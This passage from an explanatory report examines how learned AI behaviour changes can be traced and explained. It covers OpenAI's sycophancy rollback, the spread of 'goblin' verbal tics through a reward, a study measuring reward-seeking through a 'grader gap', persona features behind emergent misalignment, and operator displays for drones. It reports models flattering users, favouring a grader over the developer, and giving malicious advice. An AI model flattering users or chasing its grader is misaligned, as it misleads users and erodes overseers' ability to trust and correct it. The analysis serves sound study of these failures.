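Written replies to an agent contain more information than a keypress, but they can be unfair, as when a user objects to code that does exactly what they asked for. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes a language model that classifies the replies that a company's senior engineers send to a coding assistant. The model labels each reply as positive or negative, categorises the reason for each negative one and records separately whether the criticism was fair. It counts a request repeated in different words as an implicit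 rejection.

With such labels, a team training a model could check whether the model began asking more questions after a rise in justified complaints about hasty edits or after a rise in complaints about correct edits. The team would also need to read a sample of the original replies, because a judge that misclassifies them would introduce the same error into both the training and the explanation.

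## OpenAI's two investigations of changed chatbot behaviour

Cursor found the causes of Composer's unwanted habits but published few of the figures behind them. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has published longer accounts of two changes in its models. After an update in April 2025, ChatGPT began to flatter users, and from late 2025 successive models mentioned goblins more and more often.

Both cases are relevant because many small incentives added up to behaviour nobody had asked for, and because OpenAI described how it looked for the cause. Neither is a pure case of implicit feedback, since the flattery involved explicit thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and the goblins involved a reward that OpenAI designed for training. The operators here are OpenAI's own staff, who decide whether to release or withdraw a model. Most of the evidence comes from the company itself, and nobody tested whether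 its explanations helped users.

### Several improvements that added up to flattery

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Engineers tested many small adjustments separately and combined them into one new version. The model first learned from examples of ideal answers, a step called *supervised fine-tuning*, and then from several reward signals at once. These signals measured things such as whether an answer was correct and safe, and whether users liked it. The weight of each signal influenced the model's final behaviour.

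OpenAI's update of 25 April 2025 combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they may have caused *sycophancy*, a tendency to please users at the expense of honest advice. The company believes the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The ratings probably added to the effect, because people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

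Suppose, for example, that a frank answer about a weak business plan initially earns 0.20 more reward than a flattering one, and that three changes to the training each reduce that lead by 0.08.

| Changes included | Lead of the frank answer |
|---|---|
| None | 0.20 |
| Any one | 0.12 |
| Any two | 0.04 |
| All three | −0.04 |

If engineers test each change separately, the frank answer still gets a higher reward than the flattering one. When all three changes are combined, the flattering answer gets the higher reward, by only 0.04. Reinforcement learning keeps making the higher-rated answer more likely, so a small difference in reward can become a large difference in behaviour.

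*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times report based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, gives a simpler explanation. It reports that OpenAI's teams examined the update and found a single cause, too much weight on the exchanges that users had liked. In the invented example, both accounts could be true. Engineers who removed the ratings would stop the flattery and might conclude that the ratings alone had caused it, but removing either of the other changes would also have stopped it.

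OpenAI could test which changes caused the flattery by retraining the model several times, leaving out a different change each time. It doesn't report doing this, so its explanation is an informed judgement, not an experimental result. OpenAI also says that memory made the flattery worse in some cases but, as far as it knows, didn't increase it in general.

### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on stored questions without live users, generally gave good results. None of the tests it used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy, although Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that its competitor Anthropic developed such a test in 2022.

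The company also ran an *A/B test*, which compares users' reactions to two versions, as Cursor later did with Composer 1.5. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers of this candidate, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it every day. Coming back is implicit feedback, so implicit feedback helped determine which version OpenAI released, even though the new reward signal relied on explicit ratings.

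This was a poor check on the new reward, because both depended on what users liked, a weakness that Cursor's test may share.

Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, because some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Three employees described a clearer warning to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, saying that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up an internal Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Either way, managers gave good figures more weight than an impression that something was off, which OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

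Users complained at once. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The version it restored, known as GG, had the same fault to some degree. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that these included GG, released in late March. OpenAI kept GG because it didn't want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. As with the hospital robot, the explanation depends on the starting point. Comparing HH with GG can show what changed in April, but not any flattery that GG had already learned.

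The choice of starting point had practical consequences. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Their report covers the chatbot's behaviour throughout the spring and summer, not just the few days when HH was in use, and it doesn't establish how much any one version contributed.

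### What the company told users

OpenAI expected the change to be subtle, so it didn't prepare users for it, and its release notes contained too little information. On the day of the release, Altman wrote on X that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality". After the rollback, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* listed remedies such as new training techniques and instructions that would steer the model away from flattery. The software blogger Willison (2025) criticised this first statement as "relatively thin" but compared OpenAI's later, longer account to a good post-mortem of a service outage.

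OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even if its A/B results are good. It also promised to announce small updates along with their known limitations. A notice such as "this version may agree with you too readily" would help people decide how much to rely on the chatbot's praise. However, OpenAI couldn't have written that notice on 25 April, because it recognised the problem only after the release.

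### A word that kept appearing

The second investigation began after users complained that GPT-5.1, launched in November 2025, was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked the model's answers for verbal tics, which *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines as recurrent expressions or patterns that have little to do with what the situation requires. A safety researcher had noticed a few harmless mentions of goblins and gremlins in the model's metaphors and asked colleagues to include both words in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% after the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

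A rise of 175% makes a word 2.75 times as common, but the word may still be rare. If one answer in 10,000 used to mention a goblin, fewer than three in 10,000 would afterwards, and no user could detect that from their own conversations. The rise could also have happened without any change in the model, if more people were asking about fantasy games. To rule this out, investigators need a baseline of text written for similar purposes and audiences, which *Verbal tics in frontier language models* recommends. OpenAI didn't find the numbers especially alarming at this point.

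With GPT-5.4, staff and users noticed a larger increase. ChatGPT let users choose its personality, and OpenAI found that the "Nerdy" one produced only 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI reasoned that if the model had merely picked up a trend from the internet, the mentions would be spread more evenly.

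This is still a correlation. The instructions for the Nerdy personality asked for playful language and told the model to acknowledge the strangeness of the world, which might lead it to mention goblins even if training had never rewarded them. People who choose a nerdy personality may also be more likely to bring up goblins themselves. The instructions can't directly explain the third of all mentions that occurred in responses without the Nerdy personality.

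### From the personality to its reward

During reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to the same task. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, it tended to give the answers with these words a higher score.

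This comparison is closer to a causal test because differences between tasks can't explain the result. But 76.2% is a proportion of datasets, not of answers, and doesn't show how much higher the scores were. If the reward had no tendency either way, the figure would be about 50%. The difference from 50% is more convincing if there were more datasets. With 21, for example, 76.2% would be 16 datasets, and chance alone would produce a result at least that high about once in 75 audits.

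The comparison also can't show that the reward responded to the word itself. Answers with goblins may have been more playful in other ways, and the reward may have responded to that. Goblins would become more common all the same, as four invented answers to one task show:

| Answer | Mentions a goblin | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.9 |
| B | Yes | 0.7 |
| C | No | 0.7 |
| D | No | 0.5 |

The average reward is 0.7, so training makes answer A more likely and answer D less likely. The model therefore learns to mention goblins more often, even if the reward measures only playfulness and the goblin in answer A was incidental.

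Engineers could test how the word affects the score by replacing "little goblin" with "little fault" in an otherwise identical answer and scoring both versions. This would require no new training, but OpenAI doesn't describe such a test.

### How the habit spread

The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but the model also mentioned goblins without them. OpenAI tracked the mentions during training in both conditions and found that they rose by nearly the same factor. For example, if the rate with the instructions tripled from 1% to 3%, the rate without them might have tripled from 0.01% to 0.03%. The company concludes that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training to the model's other answers.

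That is plausible, because the model uses the same weights in both conditions. But the evidence is again a correlation, since something else in training, such as another reward signal, could have raised both rates.

Reusing the model's answers as training data may have spread the habit further. Training rewarded a playful style, some of the rewarded answers mentioned goblins, and the model began to mention them more often. Engineers then used the model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which trained the model directly to mention goblins. This forms a feedback loop like the simulated tutor's.

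OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as verbal tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate. The search confirms that the model could have learned the habit from this data, but doesn't show how much of the habit came from it. Influence functions could in principle estimate this.

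OpenAI found the cause too late for GPT-5.5, which was already in training. Employees who tried the model in Codex noticed the goblins immediately, and the company added an instruction against them. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the public learned of the instruction from a file OpenAI had posted online. The file included the instruction twice, and it forbade any mention of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. OpenAI published its explanation later that week, with a command for running Codex without the instruction. Users can therefore compare the model's behaviour with and without the instruction, but this doesn't test OpenAI's account of where the habit came from.

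### What a causal test would require

Two later events help to separate the effect of the Nerdy instructions from the effect of training. OpenAI retired the personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned goblins less often. The retirement comes close to testing whether offering the personality caused some of the mentions, but it can't test the effect of the reward, which had changed the weights months earlier. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did without it, so the instructions can't be the whole explanation.

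A direct test of the reward would be to train two copies of a model that differ only in whether they receive the Nerdy reward. OpenAI removed the reward from its training, but it also filtered examples with creature words out of the data. If mentions of goblins disappear from its later models' output, that won't show which measure was responsible.

*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an experiment that isolates part of a reward. A language model acts as a judge and scores another model's answers, and a trait of the judge, such as a preference between elephants and tigers, can pass to the other model through the scores. The researchers had two judges with different traits score every answer and trained the model on

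r = c + αs

Here c is the average of the two scores and s is half the difference between them. If the judges give an answer 0.8 and 0.6, c is 0.7 and s is 0.1. With α = 1, the reward is the first judge's score, 0.8. With α = 0, the reward is c, the part both judges share, and the trait no longer passed to the model in either of the settings tested. The trait had been carried by s, which made up only a few per cent of the variation in the reward. OpenAI could run a similar experiment by training one copy of a model on the Nerdy reward without the advantage it gives to mentions of creatures.

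Such an experiment could confirm that the reward spread the goblins, but OpenAI's account still wouldn't explain why the reward favoured creatures. The published part of the personality's instructions includes a request for playfulness but none for goblins. The feedback loop starts with rewarded answers that already contain the tic, so it doesn't explain where the first goblins came from either, and OpenAI concedes that the pattern may have begun before GPT-5.1. Without knowing why the reward favoured creatures, engineers can remove it but can't predict which habit the next reward will encourage.

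If the reward relied on a written description of the personality, engineers could reword the description and score the same answers again. Small differences in wording can matter. In one setting in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, an effect held with the original sentence about a persona's preference but not with two other sentences that expressed the same preference.

### A habit, or an attempt to satisfy the grader

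As with Composer's broken tool calls, one question is whether the model was trying to earn the reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) test for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, joint work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. They train two copies of a model on separate sets of invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. In one set, the grader rewards a certain way of writing Python code and the developer prefers another. In the other set, the two ways are swapped.

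The researchers then count how often each copy uses the first style. If one copy uses it in 70% of tasks and the other in 20%, the *grader gap* is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. Since the two copies differ only in the documents they learned from, the gap measures how much a belief about the grader affects behaviour. On checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model from before its safety training, the gap tended to grow during reinforcement learning. The gaps between other authorities, such as the user and the developer, stayed near zero.

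Højmark and colleagues checked the method on a model that another organisation had trained to exploit its rewards. The gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A similar test could show whether a model mentions goblins because it expects a reward for doing so. Goblins also appeared where the Nerdy reward didn't apply, which fits a habit better than a deliberate strategy.

### Comparing two versions of a model

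OpenAI could start investigating the goblins with a word search because people had noticed the word. The flattery reached the public because no test measured it. *Model diffing* compares two versions of a model to find differences that nobody specified in advance. The term usually refers to comparing the versions' internal representations, but researchers can also compare only their answers.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, gave 1,000 prompts from real conversations to the preview and stable versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. A language model described the differences between each pair of answers and grouped the ones that recurred. Among other differences, it found that the preview version used more tables. A count confirmed this, with tables in 13.9% of the preview version's answers and 0.7% of the stable version's.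 Nobody had documented the change before.

An operator can do this without access to the model's internals, as long as both versions are still available. But 1,000 prompts would probably miss a word that appears in one answer in 10,000. The method also missed a difference the researchers already knew about. Kempf and colleagues found that a model that had learned to assume its user was a woman never stated this assumption in its answers to these prompts.

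Comparing internal representations might detect such a difference. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called *activations*. A *sparse autoencoder* is a program that breaks these down into features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally each feature corresponds to a concept that people can recognise.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI used this method to study a change in GPT-4o's behaviour. After training on bad advice in one narrow field, such as car maintenance, the model gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. For example, it suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

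The researchers recorded the activity of 2.1 million features on 44 test questions, before and after the training, and selected the 1,000 whose activity had risen most. They then artificially strengthened each of these in the original model, a technique called *steering*, and identified the ten that most strongly produced malicious answers. Weakening these features in the altered models made their answers less malicious. The most influential feature corresponded to a "toxic persona".

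A rise in a feature's activity is only correlated with the change in behaviour, and the feature may be a by-product of that change. Steering tests causation because it alters the feature while keeping the question and the weights the same. But it shows only that the feature can produce the behaviour, not which training data strengthened the feature. Wang and colleagues knew which data were responsible because they had chosen them. They had also started with a known behaviour and a way to score it, which OpenAI lacked for sycophancy in April 2025.

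### Features that only look new

Another way to compare two versions is a *crosscoder*, which learns one set of features for both. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, applied it to Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, before and after its training as a chatbot. Each feature has a strength in the original (or base) model and another in the chat model. The crosscoder compares them with the score

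Δ = ½ × (1 + (chat − base) / larger of the two)

A feature with a strength of 2 in both models scores 0.5. If its strength is 2 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model, it scores 0.975. Researchers treat a score above 0.9 as a sign that a feature exists only in the chat model. The standard crosscoder had 3,176 features above that threshold, but Minder and colleagues showed that most were affected by one of two errors.

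The standard method penalises strength to keep few features active. If a concept plays a smaller part in the base model, the penalty can push its strength there to zero, even though the concept is still present. A concept can also look new in the chat model because the base model expresses it through a different combination of features. Minder and colleagues check for both errors by measuring how well a supposedly new feature explains the base model's activations. They also trained a crosscoder that keeps only the most active features instead of penalising strength, which largely avoided the errors. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses this version for the same reason.

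Crosscoders can also make the opposite error. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) notes that standard crosscoders tend to miss features that exist in only one model, because their training favours features that help to describe both.

Because of these errors, an engineer who relied on the standard score to explain an update might report that it had introduced a concept when it had only made an existing one more prominent. GPT-5.1 presumably didn't learn the concept of a goblin from the Nerdy reward, since the word is common in stories, so it would be more useful to ask which features became more active.

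Model diffing could have shown OpenAI whether training had strengthened a narrow feature for creatures or a broader one for whimsical language. If weakening a single feature had removed mentions of goblins, raccoons and pigeons together, engineers would have known that these were one habit without searching for each animal by name. They could also have checked whether the same feature was active with and without the Nerdy instructions. Finding it active in both cases would be better evidence of transfer than the rates of creature mentions rising together.

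For the April update, comparing HH with GG might have revealed a stronger feature for praise or agreement before the release, if someone had chosen suitable questions and read through the features that had changed most. The expert testers would then have had a measurement to support their unease. This comparison could still have missed the flattery that both versions shared, so the engineers would also have needed an older checkpoint. To link the feature to the ratings, they would have had to retrain the model without the ratings.

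## Displays for operators who supervise uncrewed vehicles

Someone who supervises a dozen drones may have less than half a minute to judge a revised plan, whereas OpenAI's engineers could spend weeks tracing a new behaviour in a chatbot. The operator also has to divide their attention between any explanation and a map, vehicle positions and incoming messages.

Controlling one uncrewed vehicle remotely has traditionally taken a team. An international group of defence researchers developed the Allied IMPACT control system to demonstrate that one operator could supervise more than a dozen vehicles of different types. Wark, Nowina-Krowicki and colleagues describe the system in OZCHI's *Interaction Design for Explainable AI* (2018), a collection of workshop papers. The software combines incoming reports into a single picture, works out the constraints on each vehicle and offers the operator options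 for assigning tasks. A change to one report can affect the picture, the constraints and the options.

Uncrewed vehicles change their plans when the weather, the fuel or the enemy's position changes. Most don't learn from implicit feedback, but they are included here because research on them provides the best evidence about displays for trained operators, although many participants in the experiments only played the part of an operator.

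### Three levels of transparency

Much of this research uses a model from the US Army Research Laboratory, which Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, introduced. *Situation awareness* means noticing what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. An *agent* in this context is software that plans for the vehicles or controls them. The model sorts the information an operator might need about the agent into three levels:

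| Level | What the display shows | Example from a search for a missing man |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the agent is doing or proposing | Send the drone Hawk. |
| 2 | Why | Hawk is the fastest aircraft available. |
| 3 | What the agent expects, and how sure it is | Hawk should arrive first, but the search may take longer than planned. |

Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator in a hurry may need only levels 1 and 3. They aim to calibrate trust, not simply increase it, so a display that shows an agent to be unreliable ought to reduce the operator's trust in it. In 2018, Chen and other researchers extended the model to include information passing from the operator to the agent.

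### Choosing between two plans

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado et al., 2016) reports the best-known test of the model. Participants directed a group of uncrewed vehicles, and for each mission an agent recommended plan A and offered plan B as an alternative. Every participant completed eight missions with each of three versions of the display. In three of every eight missions, plan A was the wrong choice because of information from outside the agent, such as the commander's intentions.

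The first version showed only the plans. The second added the agent's reasons, such as a vehicle's speed or sensor coverage, as text and as a graphic with wedges of different sizes. The third added what the agent was unsure about, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed. The figures in the first two columns below come from *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence research agency, and the third column is derived from them.

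| Display | Accepted plan A when it was right | Rejected plan A when it was wrong | Right choices in eight missions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% | 5.5 |
| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% | 6.4 |
| Plans, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 6.9 |

People who saw only the plans did little better than if they had accepted every recommendation, which would have given them five right choices. Reasons helped participants both to accept good advice and to reject bad advice. Information about uncertainty helped mainly with rejecting bad advice, probably because participants could see where the agent's knowledge might be incomplete.

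Participants took no longer to decide with the fuller displays and did not report a higher workload. They trusted the agent's recommendations more with the fullest display than with the plainest.

Participants in the experiment had an easier task than operators who supervise a system that learns. The agent was wrong in more than a third of the missions, so participants had good reason to look for errors. The supporting information was also accurate every time, even when the recommendation was wrong. When a system explains its behaviour by a learned preference, the explanation may be false. For example, software may report that porters prefer the lift when they are taking it because cleaners have blocked the corridor.

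### When more information did not help

Other experiments in Bhaskara's review show that extra information can cancel out the benefit of an explanation. Wright and colleagues asked participants to guide a convoy with an agent that recommended route changes. Participants accepted fewer wrong recommendations when the display gave a reason, such as dense fog ahead, but this improvement disappeared when the display also gave the age of the report. Participants may have been unsure whether an hour-old report of fog was a reason to follow the advice or to doubt it.

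In an earlier experiment by Wright and colleagues, participants chose routes for a team of soldiers and a robot. Participants used more fuel when the display showed both reasons and predicted consequences than when it showed only reasons. They also spent longer at each checkpoint with either of these displays than with the basic one.

The evidence on uncertainty is mixed too. Selkowitz and colleagues found that people understood a robot's reasoning and future actions best when they could see its predictions. When the display also showed uncertainty, their scores no longer differed significantly from those with the other displays. In Stowers and colleagues' *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), people performed better when the display included uncertainty but seemed to find it less usable. Bhaskara points out that these studies are hard to compare because they added different information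 at what looks like the same level of transparency. The helpful additions, though, were directly relevant to the operator's decision, as uncertainty was to the choice between A and B in the experiment by Mercado and colleagues. Participants who saw the age of a fog report had to work out its significance for themselves.

Transparency mostly helped in later experiments, but with limits. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, participants had 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject advice about which vehicle to send. More transparency made their decisions more accurate, but it didn't offset the harm from having less time. *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023) reports that transparency led people to decide faster and check the automation less. On high-risk missions, they checked it more, reported more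 workload and were better at rejecting wrong advice.

The Army Research Laboratory's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* describes an experiment in which transparency increased trust in a robot only for collecting or filtering information. A display that lists the signals a system learned from might similarly convince operators that the signals are real, but not that the software interpreted them correctly.

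Operators may do better if they choose which explanations to read. In another paper in the OZCHI collection, Vered and colleagues gave 36 students a complex military planning task in which an agent proposed two plans and the students could reject both. In one version, they opened explanations when they wanted them, and in the other they went through them in a fixed order. Students were about 15% faster when they could choose, and their trust ratings rose from 3.66 to 4.04. They were right 55% of the time instead of 51%, but this difference could be due to chance.

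Explanations on demand work well when the system has just prompted the operator for a decision, because the operator knows there is something to investigate. But an operator who believes a robot hasn't changed is unlikely to open its history. A system that adapts gradually therefore also needs a way to get the operator's attention.

### An experiment with military pilots

In the most relevant recent study, *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) asked 24 US Army aviators to perform four tasks at once on a desktop simulator: responding to warning lights, setting radios, keeping a moving circle on a target and balancing fuel between tanks. The software estimated their workload from the demands of the tasks and could take over a task or hand one back when the estimate crossed a threshold. It didn't learn from the aviators, but the division of work kept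 changing, so they had the same practical problem as operators whose system does learn from them.

In half the sessions, a panel showed the estimated workload and the thresholds, and let the aviators adjust to some extent how the software made its decisions. The other half had no panel. Vogl and colleagues conclude that the panel increased workload, and they recommend hiding such information by default and showing it on demand.

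The published averages don't clearly support this. The figures below combine the sessions with and without automatic handovers. The multitasking score is shown in its original direction, which the researchers had reversed so that higher values would mean more workload.

| | Without the panel | With the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated workload (out of 100) | 61.4 | 61.0 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.63 | 0.80 |
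| Understanding of the situation (out of 1) | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Anticipation of what comes next (out of 1) | 0.29 | 0.63 |

The aviators rated their workload almost the same in both conditions. According to the summary, the panel made multitasking less efficient and anticipation worse, but in the published averages both improved with the panel and only understanding got worse. Unless the table contains an error, the study is weak evidence that explanations overload pilots. It also can't separate the effect of the information from that of the panel's extra controls.

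### How Allied IMPACT traces a change

The displays above explain one recommendation at a time. An operator supervising a dozen vehicles also needs to know how a single new fact has affected all of them. Wark and colleagues designed Allied IMPACT's provenance tracking to show this.

Suppose a new intelligence report places an enemy radar further north. The software enlarges the area that aircraft must avoid. Drone 7's planned route now crosses this area, so the software advises the operator to reassess that drone's task. An operator who sees only the advice can't tell what prompted it, or that the same report may soon affect drones 3 and 9.

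A program connected to the system's central message hub records each of these steps. It uses PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium standard that describes a history as a set of links between *entities* (such as reports and tasks), *activities* (such as an update) and *agents* (the people, vehicles or programs involved). To explain the advice, the software can follow the links back from drone 7's task to the radar report. It can also follow them forward from the report to every task that depends on it. A query over a self-adaptive network's stored history can find similar connections, but Allied IMPACT also turns them into a narrated account.

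The software arranges the links as a tree. The main message, in this case that drone 7 needs a new assessment, is at the centre, and the branches supply background and detail. The software removes branches according to its estimate of what the operator already knows, needs and has time for. An animated presenter then explains the sequence aloud, while a table lists the events and a map highlights the places involved. The operator gets a notice that something has changed and that an explanation is available, but the explanation doesn't start by itself.

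Lange's *Autonomous decision provenance as a requirement for building trust* describes the underlying provenance model as minimal and the tree as a way to add knowledge about the subject and how to present it. Someone has to supply that knowledge, because the provenance links show that one item depended on another, but not why that matters to the operator.

Wark and colleagues demonstrate the method on updates to an intelligence report but report no test with operators, so it is unknown whether the narrated account helps anyone understand a change faster or decide better than a line of text would. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021), a domain expert watching several drones reported looking mainly at the map to see where they were going. A spoken account would leave such an operator's eyes free, but listening to it takes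 longer than glancing at a display.

### Why a gradual change needs a different account

The hospital's delivery robot would be harder for this method to explain than drone 7. The robot's score on Thursday evening depends on Thursday's trolley trip and on the previous score, which depends on the trip before that, and so on back to Monday. The record would be complete, but if the software shortened the account by removing the most distant branches, it would keep Thursday's trip and drop the other four. The account would then wrongly present the last signal as the whole cause. A shortened account of the radar is still accurate, because the area drone 7 would cross is a real reason for it to need a new assessment.

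Treating repeated updates of the same value as one step solves this problem. "Five trips by the lift, Monday to Thursday" takes no more space than "one trip on Thursday" and is correct.

The three levels of transparency have a similar gap. A display could accurately report that the robot is taking the lift, that the lift's score is above the threshold and that delivery should take six minutes, without showing the dispatcher that the robot used the corridor until Thursday. Chen and colleagues do cite a recommendation that displays show how an agent's purpose, process and performance have developed. But every delivery arrived on time by either route, so a record of performance might not reveal the change.

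### A proposed screen for the delivery robot

The screen below is a proposal that nobody has built or tested. It shows what the dispatcher might see on Thursday evening, and the delivery counts are invented. Only the first row appears automatically, but the dispatcher can open the others.

| Part of the screen | Content |
|---|---|
| Notice | The robot now reaches the ward by the service lift instead of the main corridor. |
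| Before and now | Monday to Thursday afternoon: 14 of 14 deliveries by the corridor. Since then: 2 of 2 by the lift. |
| Learned value | Score for the lift: 0.20, 0.28, 0.35, 0.42, 0.48, 0.53. The route changes above 0.50. |
| Signals | Five porters took trolleys by the lift. Without any one of these trips, the robot would still use the corridor. |
| Not known | The software treats these trips as a preference. It has no information about why the porters took the lift. |
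| Controls | Keep this route and stop learning / Return to the corridor / Mark these trips as an exception |

The row "Before and now" addresses the operator's first question, whether anything has changed. The experiments above provide no direct evidence for this row, because none tested an explanation of behaviour that had changed through learning. The expert's concentration on the map suggests showing both routes there, the old one as a dashed line and the new one as a solid line. The comparison must also cover the same situation, because the change might be an illusion if the two recent deliveries went to a different ward. The counts matter too, because two trips by the lift are much weaker evidence of a lasting change than twenty.

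The learned value is the row most likely to distract people, because 0.53 is accurate but doesn't help them decide what to do. Residents who could step through similar charts of their heating software rarely did, although a professional dispatcher would have more reason to look. The timeline is still useful for investigating the change, because it shows that the score began to rise on Monday and has only just passed the threshold. It should therefore appear only when the dispatcher opens it, and always with the threshold marked.

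Allied IMPACT shows that software can record where a change came from, so the list of signals is feasible. The wording has to change as signals accumulate. After Friday's sixth trip, it would read "any five of these six trips would have been enough". Grouping trips can also hide an important difference, for instance if one porter used the lift only because a patient urgently needed a delivery, so the dispatcher should be able to open the group and see each trip.

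The row "Not known" has the best support, though the evidence is indirect. In the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, showing the agent's uncertainty raised correct rejection from 67% to 81%, and the agent's mistakes came from missing information, as the robot's would. A dispatcher who reads that the software has no information about the porters' reasons may remember the cleaners in the corridor. Given the mixed results in other studies, one sentence about the most important gap is probably better than a list of all the software's uncertainties.

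### Freeze, undo and mark as an exception

Drone operators already have related controls. *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (2020) describes how an operator can let a drone track a victim without asking for confirmation, and can withdraw this permission in weather that the drone's vision software was not trained for. Withdrawing permission limits what the drone may do next, but the operator of a learning system also has to decide what to do with what it has already learned.

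The robot's scoring rule shows how much the choice of control matters:

| The dispatcher's action | Score afterwards | Effect of another trolley trip by the lift |
|---|---|---|
| Stop learning | 0.528 | None, and the robot keeps using the lift |
| Delete the latest signal | 0.475 | The score rises to 0.528, and the robot returns to the lift |
| Undo the entire change | 0.200 | The score rises to 0.280, and the robot stays in the corridor |
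| Undo the change and mark the period as an exception | 0.200 | None until the exception ends |

A dispatcher who wants to restore the corridor route could misunderstand a button labelled "Freeze" and press it, which would keep the lift route instead. The proposed label therefore states both effects. Freezing would have preserved the corridor route only if the dispatcher had done it before Thursday's trip.

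Undoing the change restores the old route only briefly if the cause remains. If the corridor stays blocked for another week, five more trips would send the robot back to the lift. Marking the period as an exception prevents this because the software ignores the trips until the dispatcher reports that the corridor is open again. The dispatcher must be able to mark past days as well as future ones because, as with the exception flagging that Yang and Newman proposed for the Nest, people may recognise an exception only later.

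The option to approve an action "this time only" could matter more on a battlefield. In a scenario from *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), an uncrewed ground vehicle carrying a wounded soldier takes a detour that exceeds its risk limit, and the commander approves it. Analysis of the mission later helps to optimise the vehicle for future use. If the software treated the approval as a general preference for taking risks, one emergency could make the vehicle take more risks on ordinary supply runs. A commander who could limit the approval to that one detour would prevent this without having to remember to correct the vehicle later.

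The software could also ask before it changes its behaviour. Vogl and colleagues tested this in half of the sessions by letting the aviators decide whether the software should take over a task or return one. In the other half, the software made these changes without asking. The aviators' average score for understanding the situation was 0.84 when they decided and 0.64 when they didn't. One of the questions was which tasks the software had taken over in the preceding period, so the score partly measures whether operators notice changes.

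Part of the difference is unsurprising, because people remember their own decisions better than events in the background. That may be reason enough to require a dispatcher's approval for an important change. On Wednesday, the software could have asked whether the robot should switch to the lift if one more porter went that way. Requiring approval for every learned change would be impractical with a dozen vehicles, and a hurried operator might start approving requests without reading them.

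### How many notices an operator can use

Every notice takes attention away from the vehicles. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, one domain expert thought a weather alert was unimportant and potentially confusing, and recommended explaining only critical events. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research that attributes the disuse of automation mainly to false alarms. An accurate notice about a learned change can have the same effect if the operator doesn't need the information.

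Suppose an operator supervises 12 vehicles, each with 20 learned values, and the software checks every value once a day. That makes 1,680 checks a week. If only two changes a week matter to the operator, even a selective threshold produces many unnecessary notices:

| Threshold | Share of important changes reported | Share of other checks that produce a notice | Notices a week | Share of notices that matter |
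|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 2% | 35 | 5% |
| Medium | 80% | 0.5% | 10 | 16% |
| High | 50% | 0.05% | 2 | 54% |

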